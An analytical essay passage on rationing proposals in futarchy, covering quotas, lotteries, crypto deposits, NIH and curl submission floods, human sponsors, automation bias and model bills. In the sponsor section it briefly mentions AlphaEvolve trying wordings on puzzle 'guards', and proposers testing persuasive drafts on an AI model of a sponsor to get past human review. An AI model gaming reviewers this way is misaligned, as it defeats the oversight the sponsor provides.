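| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

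If proposers' predictions have no correlation with the metric, they are in effect submitting ten random drafts. Even a correlation of 0.5 preserves more than two-thirds of the gain in the metric. Less accurate screening hurts people when errors follow a bell curve, because the winner's value falls along with the overstatement, but it can help them when errors are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, ten random drafts produce a winner worth 1.1 points, compared with 0.04 for a perfectly screened million. A quota therefore protects people from loopholes mainly when proposers aren't good at predicting the metric, which AI forecasters are making less likely.

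The cost of drafting matters in a similar way. Suppose each point on the metric is worth $1 million to a proposer. If each extra draft costs $1,000 in staff time, it pays to stop after about 450 drafts, and the best one raises the metric by about 4.2 points. If AI reduces the cost to $1 per draft, it pays to continue to about 300,000, and the best one raises the metric by about 6.5 points. Human proposers couldn't afford to search through many drafts, so a quota might have limited both search and submission, but with cheap AI drafting it limits only submission.

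Quotas can make prices harder to interpret, because more of the search for a proposal then happens where traders can't see it. Requiring proposers to disclose how many drafts they compared would help if anyone could check the number, but a proposer could easily run part of the search elsewhere and leave it out of the count.

### Lotteries

In a lottery, officials would pick submitted proposals at random, and the market would then judge those picked. The draw ignores scores, so a highly optimized proposal is no more likely to be picked than any other. But the draw can't undo the optimization that took place before people submitted their proposals.

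If ten submissions are each the best of 100,000 drafts, a random pick raises the metric by an average of 6.2 points and value by 3.1. The market's first choice would raise them by 6.9 and 3.4, so using a lottery instead makes very little difference. If everyone submitted all their drafts unscreened, a random pick would typically be an ordinary draft, and the market would reject it half the time. The average gain in value would then be only 0.28 points, counting rejections as zero.

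The same thing happens in the harmful pool. If officials drew 365 drafts at random from an unscreened million, about 29 would pass and value would fall by about 20 points. But if proposers had already discarded the drafts that wouldn't pass, all 365 would pass and value would fall by about 250 points.

A lottery can discourage private search if searching costs money and the draw comes afterward. In the example with $1 drafts, a 1% chance of being drawn cuts a proposer's expected reward from $1 million to $10,000 per point, so the most profitable number of drafts falls from about 300,000 to about 3,700. The best draft then raises the metric by about 5.1 points instead of 6.5. That is a modest effect for turning away 99% of submissions, and it disappears if drafting is free or if officials draw the names of proposers first and let the winners write their proposals later.

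Lotteries need some limit on entries. If a residents' group enters one proposal and a company enters 9,999, the company will get nearly every place. A ticket price would stop this, but then most places would go to whoever could afford the most tickets, much as in an auction.

Hanson's plan applies a lottery to approved changes rather than to proposals, rejecting about 5% of them at random. Because it would block good and bad policies at the same rate, it would leave the average value of an adopted policy unchanged.

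### Deposits, stakes and waiting periods in crypto organizations

Crypto organizations usually ration proposals by asking proposers to tie up money. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* describes MetaDAO's early rules, from when it had considered 21 proposals. To deter spam, MetaDAO required proposers to supply liquidity (money and tokens for others to trade against) for their own markets. Each market ran for three days by default. For grants, MetaDAO recommended between $2,000 and $20,000 of liquidity, and at least 20% of the grant's expected size.

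This deposit has an advantage over a fee because it supplies some of the money needed to price each proposal. Traders who know more than the proposer can profit by trading against that money, so they have a reason to read the proposal. But the deposit does little to limit well-funded proposers if they can withdraw what is left afterward. At 5% annual interest, tying up $20,000 for three days costs about $8, plus any trading losses. A proposer with $2 million could keep 100 such markets open at a time and submit about 12,000 proposals a year.

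MetaDAO also requires proposals to clear an approval margin, which Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* gives as 3%, measured by the average "pass" price over the trading period. According to MetaDAO's disclosure in Blockworks, any three of the six people who hold keys to the shared wallet can remove or cancel a proposal. The key holders could use this power as a manual quota, and there is no published limit on how many proposals they may reject.

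None of these limits has been tested against a large number of proposals. Ethereum Classic's *ECIP 1117*, a proposal to adopt futarchy, counts 62 decisions by nine organizations using MetaDAO's system over eighteen months, an average of about one per organization every eleven weeks. This shows that the system can handle proposals at that rate, but not whether the deposits would keep an AI system with capital from submitting far more.

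Organizations that decide by vote more often require a stake. At API3, which provides data to blockchain applications, a proposer needs at least 0.1% of all staked tokens and has to wait seven days between proposals, according to API3's *Working with Proposals*. At most 1,000 accounts can meet that threshold, and each can make about 52 proposals a year, so the total can't exceed about 52,000. But someone with 1% can divide it among ten accounts and make ten proposals a week, so in practice a person's limit depends on how many tokens they have staked.

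STON.fi's *DAO Governance Rules* (2025) set the default requirement for submitting a proposal at the voting power of 1,000 tokens locked for 24 months. A long lockup is a better safeguard than a three-day deposit because a proposer who damages the organization still owns its tokens afterward. But the lockup gives the proposer a reason to care about the token price, which is already the metric in an asset futarchy, and it does nothing for people who own no tokens.

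The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which names blockchain accounts, approved a plan for a bond that a proposer can lose. In *Adding ProposalBond to ENS Governor to make proposing more accessible*, steward.estmcmxci.eth explains that the bond would let people propose with fewer tokens than usual, with 1,000 ENS suggested as a starting point. Voters could choose "for", "against", "against with penalty" or "abstain". The proposer would lose the bond only if the combined votes against exceeded the votes for, and "against with penalty" received more votes than "against". With 40 votes for, 35 against and 25 against with penalty, the proposal would fail but the proposer would get the bond back.

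Voters who decide whether a proposer loses a bond can distinguish an honest failure from an abuse of the process, but a decision market cannot. A futarchy could take the bond whenever the predicted effect was very bad, but that would punish proposers for low scores whether or not they had abused the process. A proposer who exploited a good loophole in the metric would keep the bond, because the market would predict a high score. Penalizing abuse would require a separate human judgment, as would penalizing a policy that passed and later turned out to exploit the metric.

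### Grant applications and bug reports

AI-assisted submissions have already led some institutions to set limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, now accepts at most six applications per principal investigator per calendar year, according to UMass Lowell's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. The limit took effect on September 25, 2025, according to Ohio State University's *National Institutes of Health policy update*. 404 Media reported that NIH said large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, "may unfairly strain" its review process. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI* reports that some investigators had filed more than 40 in a single round.

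NIH's cap of six applications per investigator should prevent a few people from filing 40 each, because principal investigators apply under their real names and employers and can't easily switch identities. An investigator could still draft 40 and submit the best six. NIH tries to prevent this by refusing applications that AI has substantially developed and threatening to suspend or terminate a grant if it detects such use later. The policy shows that an agency may want both a quota and a limit on AI drafting, but it is too early to tell whether the combination leads to better research.

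Selection can also favor whatever reviewers already like. *The AI Grant Writing Paradox* (Griffin, 2026), a post on the site of the grant-writing company Granted, describes a finding reported in *Nature* that proposals written with AI assistance seemed to win NIH funding more often but scored lower on novelty and looked more like projects the agency had already funded. Researchers who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this doesn't prove that AI caused either difference. A cap on the number of applications would not correct such a pattern, and it might strengthen it if researchers used their six allowed applications for their safest ideas.

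The software project curl, whose data-transfer tool runs on billions of devices, instead stopped paying people for reporting security flaws at the end of January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, recounts what happened in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure* and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Since April 2019, the program had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. More than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as worthless AI-written reports increased.

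People had urged Stenberg to charge an entry fee instead. The average reward was about $1,150, so at a 5% success rate a report earned about $58 on average. A $60 fee would have made the average report in 2025 unprofitable, while someone with a 15% success rate would still have made an average of more than $110 per report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds are difficult to handle and because a fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

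Reports fell sharply after the rewards ended, then came back in greater numbers. By spring 2026, curl was getting more than one a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. The reports were also much better, and *High-Quality Chaos* describes junk reports as no longer a problem. Halfway through one release cycle, curl had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project, although none found in the past few years was more than medium severity.

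Nobody can tell how much ending the rewards contributed to the better reports, because AI tools were improving at the same time and curl changed its reporting platform twice. Rewards alone don't explain the earlier flood of reports either, since similar projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Node, had seen little or no increase. Good submissions can overwhelm reviewers too. Stenberg was spending nearly all of the working day on security reports and worried about the rest of the team.

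LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg tried banning people who submitted AI-written reports to curl, but they could open new accounts the next day. Asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. If a futarchy limited submissions per account, people could also get around the limit by opening new accounts, unless it verified who was behind each one. Even with verified identities, a limit of five proposals each would let 200,000 people submit a million.

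Curl's developers can also check whether a reported flaw is real, so they eventually reject even convincing reports of imaginary flaws. A futarchy has no comparably quick way to test whether a proposed law would improve people's lives.

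## Requiring a human sponsor for each proposal

Someone who reads a draft law can form a view of whether it would improve people's lives, including in ways the metric ignores. A futarchy could therefore refuse to consider any proposal until an identified human sponsor has put their name, and perhaps money or reputation, behind it. This requirement could take at least four quite different forms.

The least demanding rule requires only that a person sign each proposal. This gives courts, journalists and voters someone to question, but does little else on its own. It doesn't limit how many proposals one person can sponsor, and Roberto Calderoli was the named sponsor of all 82 million amendments that overwhelmed the Italian Senate.

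A stricter rule makes sponsors stake something, such as a deposit or their professional standing. If they lose it whenever the metric falls, they have much the same incentives as traders, so someone has to judge separately whether the policy did any good.

A petition rule requires a minimum number of signatures instead of a single sponsor. Under the strictest rule, an elected or appointed body decides which proposals reach the market.

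### What a sponsor's judgment adds

In the earlier bell-curve model, adopting a draft changes value by V and the metric by M = V + u. Suppose a sponsor reads the draft and forms a separate estimate of its value:

s = V + w

Here w is the sponsor's own error. V, u and w are independent, with means of zero and standard deviations of one point. The metric and the sponsor's estimate are then equally reliable guides to V. So is the average of the whole pool, which is zero, because a typical draft differs from it by one point. All three deserve equal weight, so for a random draft

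expected V = (0 + M + s) / 3 = (M + s) / 3

A draft that scores 6 on the metric has an expected value of 3 if nobody reads it. If a sponsor reads it and estimates its value at 0, the expected value falls to 2. If the sponsor estimates it at 6, the expected value rises to 4.

A human sponsor helps because the sponsor's errors are unrelated to the metric's. A law that turns unpaid childcare into paid work raises measured output because the national accounts leave out unpaid childcare, but a parent who reads the law is unlikely to overlook that work. Sponsors also miss things, some of which the metric may capture.

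The table shows the average value of the winner if sponsors judge a million drafts and the government adopts the one with the highest M + s.

| What sponsors do | Value of the winning draft |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the metric decides alone) | 3.4 |
| Judge value independently | 4.0 |
| Judge value, with errors that have a 0.5 correlation with the metric's | 3.7 |
| Check only the metric | 3.4 |
| Sign everything without reading it | 3.4 |
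| Judge value, but respond strongly to persuasive writing | 2.6 |

If a sponsor checks only whether the metric will rise, their estimate equals M and adds nothing to what traders have already worked out. A government that mistook this estimate for an independent opinion and used the formula would expect the winning proposal to be worth 4.6 points instead of 3.4.

The last row shows the case where drafts differ a lot in how persuasive they are, which raises the standard deviation of the sponsor's error from one point to three. The winner then appears to be worth about 6.1 points but is really worth 2.6, so the government would do better without a sponsor. A proposer could find such drafts by testing wordings on an AI model of the sponsor, much as AlphaEvolve tried different wordings on the guards in the three-door puzzle.

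A sponsor won't read a million drafts, but can get most of the benefit by comparing a few finalists. Suppose ten proposers each submit the best of 100,000 drafts, as in the earlier quota example. If the sponsor compares those ten, the winner is worth about 3.8. If the sponsor sees only one finalist from the million and must accept or refuse it, the benefit disappears. That finalist scores about 6.9 on the metric, so refusing it makes sense only if the sponsor puts its value below −6.9, which would almost never happen.

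The case for a sponsor is stronger when the metric has loopholes. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier model, the top-scoring draft out of a million was worth only 0.04 points. The formula above no longer works, because it would put the value of a draft that scores 100 at about 33. But a sponsor who ignored the scores and picked the most promising of ten finalists would get about 1.1 points. The sponsor would need some discipline to disregard even a spectacular score.

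### When everything that passes becomes law

Sponsors can also prevent a lot of harm when the government adopts every proposal that passes. The next table uses the earlier pool, in which the average draft lowers value by 2 points. It assumes that sponsors read all million drafts and that a draft also has to raise the metric to become law.

| Rule | Drafts adopted | Average value of each | Total value |
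|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | about 79,000 | −0.68 | about −54,000 |
| Sponsors sign if s is above 0 | about 23,000 | −0.14 | about −3,100 |
| Sponsors sign if M + s is above 2 | about 6,900 | +0.27 | about +1,900 |

Sponsors who sign whatever looks good to them prevent most of the damage. The total is positive only if they also account for the poor quality of the pool, which changes the expected value of a draft to (M + s − 2) / 3.

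This gain depends on sponsors reading nearly all the drafts they sign. If sponsors using the stricter test sign just 4% of the drafts without reading them, and the market passes the ones that raise the metric, the harm from that 4% outweighs the good from all the rest.

### Reading time and choice of sponsor

If 10,000 sponsors split a million drafts, each must read 100. At four hours per draft, that takes each sponsor 400 hours, or ten full working weeks. Sponsors could instead read only the drafts that have already passed the market. In the harmful pool, this cuts the load to about eight drafts each, but traders would then have to price all million drafts with very little money behind each one. Sponsors would also have no less to read if proposers had already discarded the drafts that would fail.

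According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), requiring a person to approve each decision is the strongest form of human oversight and also the slowest, and it "degrades into rubber-stamping" when there are too many decisions to review.

Proposers will also look for the sponsor most likely to sign. Even if sponsors are careful and mistakenly sign only 5% of bad proposals, someone with a bad proposal who can ask one sponsor after another has a better than even chance of a signature after 14 requests, and a 95% chance after 59. An AI system could send requests to all 10,000 sponsors in an afternoon. Assigning sponsors at random would prevent proposers from shopping around, as long as a refusal is final. Publishing every refusal would also help, since a signature is weaker evidence that a proposal is good if 58 other sponsors have declined it.

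A petition is less exposed to this problem because one lenient reader can't get a proposal through. If many people read a draft and judge it independently, with the same one-point errors as before, a petition that needs half of them to sign admits only drafts that would do some good. A 10% requirement admits anything with a value above about −1.3, and a 1% requirement anything above about −2.3. In most real petitions, organizers need signatures from only a small share of the public and collect them mainly from people they approach. The number of signatures then depends more on the organizers than on the policy.

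### How often people correct automated advice

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it, give some idea of how sponsors might perform. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, a net loss of nine correct answers.

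The harmful changes made up about 7% of all assessments, and would make up a larger share of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make these changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. People followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment tested only whether people would accept a wrong answer. It did not test whether they would notice a problem the AI failed to mention, which a sponsor needs to do because the summary of a draft law may leave out the law's worst feature.

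The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. If sponsors in a futarchy had to explain refusals in writing but could approve with a click, they would probably approve too many proposals.

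The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or special knowledge of it. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. These findings favor expert sponsors with something to lose over people who merely sign.

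None of these experiments closely matches a sponsor's job. The AI systems in them gave advice on questions with known answers, whereas a proposer may have chosen a draft because it is persuasive. But a sponsor could spend days on a proposal and consult people who disagree with it.

### Model bills in US legislatures

Bills in legislatures already have human sponsors. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of "model bills", which companies, industry groups and think tanks write for legislators to introduce. Reporters used software to compare known model bills with nearly a million state and federal bills. They found that legislators had introduced at least 10,000 almost entirely copied bills over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of those became law. The software matched text, so it missed bills that reworded a borrowed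 idea.

Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, had sponsored 72 copied bills, more than anyone else in the country, and was stunned to hear it. He was the main sponsor of only one. Legislators there look for co-sponsors by circulating short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author. Thirteen of the 72 bills became law. After learning more, he said he would reconsider his support for two of the bills.

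Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of model bills, and half said they knew where the text had come from. Another 20 said they didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Nearly all defended the practice or had no opinion of it.

The investigation also shows how a sponsor's judgment can fail when the information comes from the people behind the draft. The Asbestos Transparency Act required people with mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer, to seek money from a trust before suing a company. Jerry Sonnenberg, who introduced it in Colorado, relied on experts to explain it. One of them, Mark Behrens, had testified for the model bill in at least 13 states and was a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Sonnenberg said he hadn't known of the connection.

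Colorado's legislators rejected the bill twice, although 12 other states passed it. In a legislature, committees, opponents and a vote can catch what a sponsor misses. In a futarchy, the next check after the sponsor would be a market that pays traders only for predicting the metric.

Drafters of model bills also test what persuades people. A consultant to a for-profit cancer hospital chain coined the name "Right to Try" for a law on access to experimental drugs, and the law's backers tested the name on focus groups. Versions of the law passed in 41 states and then in Congress. An AI system could test far more options for both the name and the text.

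Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University, who studies conservative policy networks, found that less experienced lawmakers are more likely to use copied bills. He says these lawmakers know they are conservative and favor business but don't know how to turn that into legislation. The main network also offers regular meetings and lasting personal ties, which he thinks matter as much as the text of the bills. If he is right, sponsors with little time or expertise would be the most likely to accept whatever an AI system writes, particularly if it comes to them through people they already know.

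A copied bill can be a good one. Some model bills made it easier for members of the military to vote, and a good law in one state is worth trying in another. The investigation shows that many sponsors don't know what they are sponsoring, but it doesn't compare the effects of copied laws with those of other laws.

Critics quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report* want the public to know when outsiders have written a bill. A futarchy could require sponsors to name who drafted a proposal and who paid for the work. This would take little effort and is probably worthwhile, but the sponsors who knew they were using model bills introduced them anyway.

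### Delegates, stakes and team proposals in crypto organizations

Some crypto organizations that decide by voting already have an informal sponsor system. Lisk's *Lifecycle of a proposal* requires 300,000 delegated votes to submit a proposal. People with fewer can write a draft and ask a delegate, someone other members have lent their votes to, to submit it for them. Drafts should be open for discussion for at least two weeks before they are submitted. ENS requires 100,000 delegated tokens and also lets people with fewer submit through a delegate.

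Delegates stake some reputation, since they may lose members' delegated votes if they submit bad proposals. But neither set of rules requires a delegate to vouch for a proposal's value, and a proposer turned down by one delegate can try another.

MetaDAO uses something closer to a petition. According to Solana Compass, anyone can write a proposal for a project on MetaDAO's platform, and trading starts once holders have staked enough of the project's tokens on the proposal. The default requirement is between 200,000 and 1.5 million tokens, which is 2% to 15% of the 10 million that a new project sells to the public. Stakers risk nothing because there is no lockup or penalty. One rich holder can supply the whole amount.

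This threshold did not keep out an obvious attempt at theft. On July 31, 2026, someone proposed to send $1.57 million, effectively the entire treasury of a project called Umbra, to their own wallet. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* recounts that the attacker used about $135,000 to push the "pass" price up and the "fail" price down. Other traders sold the overpriced "pass" tokens and bought the cheap "fail" tokens. "Pass" ended up trading 17% below "fail", and the proposal was rejected.

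The market did well here without a sponsor. In a similar attack on BonkDAO, which decides by voting, the attacker bought about $4.4 million of tokens, approved their own proposal and took an estimated $20 million. But stealing a whole treasury is the easiest kind of abuse for traders to recognize, so Umbra's defense is weaker evidence that a market would reject proposals that would cost holders 1 or 2%.

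MetaDAO also makes it easier for a project's own team to pass proposals. An outsider's proposal passes only if the "pass" price is at least 3% above the "fail" price, while a team's proposal passes unless the "pass" price is more than 3% below. So a team's proposal can pass even if traders expect it to lower the token's price by 2%. Each project can change these default thresholds, and MetaDAO says it is still adjusting them.

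The lower bar makes sense if a team knows things that traders don't, or if small losses in price are mostly noise. It also lets teams take small amounts from holders repeatedly. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* describes a proposal the team presented in October 2025 to sell $6 million of new MetaDAO tokens to two venture capital firms, at 30 to 40% below the market price. The market rejected it. Creating 7 to 8% more tokens at that discount would have lowered the value of each existing token by roughly 2 to 3%, not counting anything the investors might have contributed. The deal might have passed if the bar had allowed a 3% loss.

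### Reviewers who become a power of their own

Distbit's post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that asset futarchy needs people who can reject a proposal before trading starts. In its strongest example, a company that supplies liquidity to an organization asks for a $500,000 grant for work worth $100,000. Traders think the token will be worth $0.99 if the organization pays. The company then threatens to withdraw its support if the organization refuses, which lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to $0.965. With a 2% hurdle, the proposal needs a "pass" price of about $0.984, so it passes at $0.99.

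Every price in this example is correct. Once the threat exists, paying is better than refusing, and more accurate traders would make approval more certain. The organization would be better off with a firm policy of never paying, but comparing one "pass" price with one "fail" price can't commit it to such a policy. A reviewer can reject the proposal for containing a threat.

A reviewer could also catch contracts that let a proposer avoid the promised work. In another of Distbit's examples, a proposer asks for $300,000 for a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver, under a contract that lets them choose whether to deliver it. They support the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying tokens, although the token would be worth $0.99 without the partnership. If other traders sell them 4 million tokens, skipping the work loses them $120,000 on those tokens, less than the cost of delivery, so they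 skip it and keep the payment. If traders sell them 10 million, skipping the work would lose them $300,000, so they deliver. A reviewer who reads the contract can insist on an enforceable promise before anyone trades.

Some review is simpler and only checks whether a proposal can be carried out. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026) describes a buyout of token holders that passed the market in June 2026 but could not be carried out. The proposal had no arrangement for holding the buyers' money, unclear terms for transferring intellectual property, and invalid instructions to the blockchain. A later version, which one of MetaDAO's founders reviewed, fixed these defects and also passed.

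Distbit admits that reviewers can let their own harmful proposals through and block any proposal to undo them. Review therefore prevents some attacks on the market but requires the organization to trust the reviewers. Distbit knows of no other defense against all the attacks in the post but doesn't claim that none exists.

MetaDAO shows how the interests can overlap. According to its disclosure in Blockworks, the service company that directs MetaDAO's shared wallet can remove or cancel proposals. The same company receives up to $240,000 a month under an agreement that the market approved. The disclosure describes the power to cancel as a fallback for proposals that can't otherwise execute, and nothing in it suggests abuse. But the company could in principle remove a proposal that would cut its own budget.

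A few limits would make this power less dangerous. The rules could require reviewers to publish a reason for each refusal, stay out of decisions that affect their income, and serve short terms. A separate body could hear appeals. Refusals on narrow grounds, such as threats or missing terms, are easier to check than refusals under a general power to reject bad policies. But narrow grounds also keep sponsors from judging a policy's value, which is what makes them useful when the metric is flawed.

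### Letting a legislature propose and a market veto

An ordinary legislature could judge proposals instead. A reader of *Questions about Futarchy* suggested treating the market as one house of the legislature. Elected representatives would pass a bill as they do now, and the market would veto it if traders expected it to harm the country. Traders could also estimate what would happen if the bill passed without a particular section, and representatives could then pass any version that the market rated above the status quo.

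Under this plan, no proposal becomes law just because it scores well. A law that makes people hand each other $100 bills would first need a majority of representatives to vote for it. The legislature is the sponsor, and s is its collective judgment. In the harmful pool, if the legislature passed whatever looked good to it and the market then vetoed whatever lowered the metric, the total loss would be about 3,100 points (the middle row of the earlier table) instead of 54,000. Real representatives would also draft most bills with some purpose in mind, so their pool should be better than that one.

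A veto on every proposal predicted to lower GDP would block a river cleanup that lowers it slightly but might be well worth it. A margin like the one MetaDAO gives to teams would let representatives accept some loss in the metric for something it doesn't measure. The same margin would also allow favors to their donors, as long as each did little damage to the metric.

The main loss is that the knowledge futarchy was meant to bring into government would go unused. A market with only a veto can block bad bills but can't adopt a good one that representatives dislike or haven't considered. Representatives would also regain the agenda power of Romer and Rosenthal's highway department, because they could pass their favorite version of a bill that the market wouldn't veto.

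AI would still draft bills, and lobbyists would look for ones that legislators would introduce. The use of model bills suggests that many legislators would introduce them. The market would then block bills that clearly harmed the metric, which is more protection than voters have now, but it would not block a bill for harm that the metric doesn't measure.

### What a sponsor rule keeps out

A sponsor rule favors people who can find a sponsor. Bankless mentions that MetaDAO's market once approved destroying some of its tokens against the team's wishes. That proposal would have failed if it had needed the team's backing. At national scale, a trade association that meets legislators every year could easily get a signature, while a tenant with an idea for a better housing law might not know whom to ask. Assigning free sponsors at random would be fairer to the tenant than making proposers find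 their own.

A firm that would profit from a proposal could also bribe someone to sponsor it. Suppose a firm would make $9 million from a policy, and the sponsor has a 10% chance of losing a $100,000 deposit. The sponsor expects to lose $10,000 by signing, so any secret payment between $10,000 and $9 million leaves both of them better off. Preventing this would require a deposit of about $90 million, ten times the firm's gain, which almost no honest sponsor could afford.

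A sponsor rule can lose far more than it gains when most drafts are harmless. In the earlier pool where the average draft did neither good nor harm, a market with no sponsors produced a net gain of about 282,000 points from a million compatible drafts. Sponsors who read every draft and judged well would raise this to about 304,000. If each of the 10,000 sponsors had time for only ten drafts and refused to sign the rest, the total would fall to about 30,000. Sponsors would have to read about 93% of the million drafts just to match the market with no sponsors.

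Good proposals that differ from what people usually write would probably have the most trouble getting a sponsor. A sponsor with a few hours can check a familiar idea, such as a change to parking rules, much more easily than a tax reform that depends on forty small adjustments working together. If an AI system found a reform like that, a careful sponsor might reasonably decline to sign it because they couldn't tell whether it exploited a loophole.
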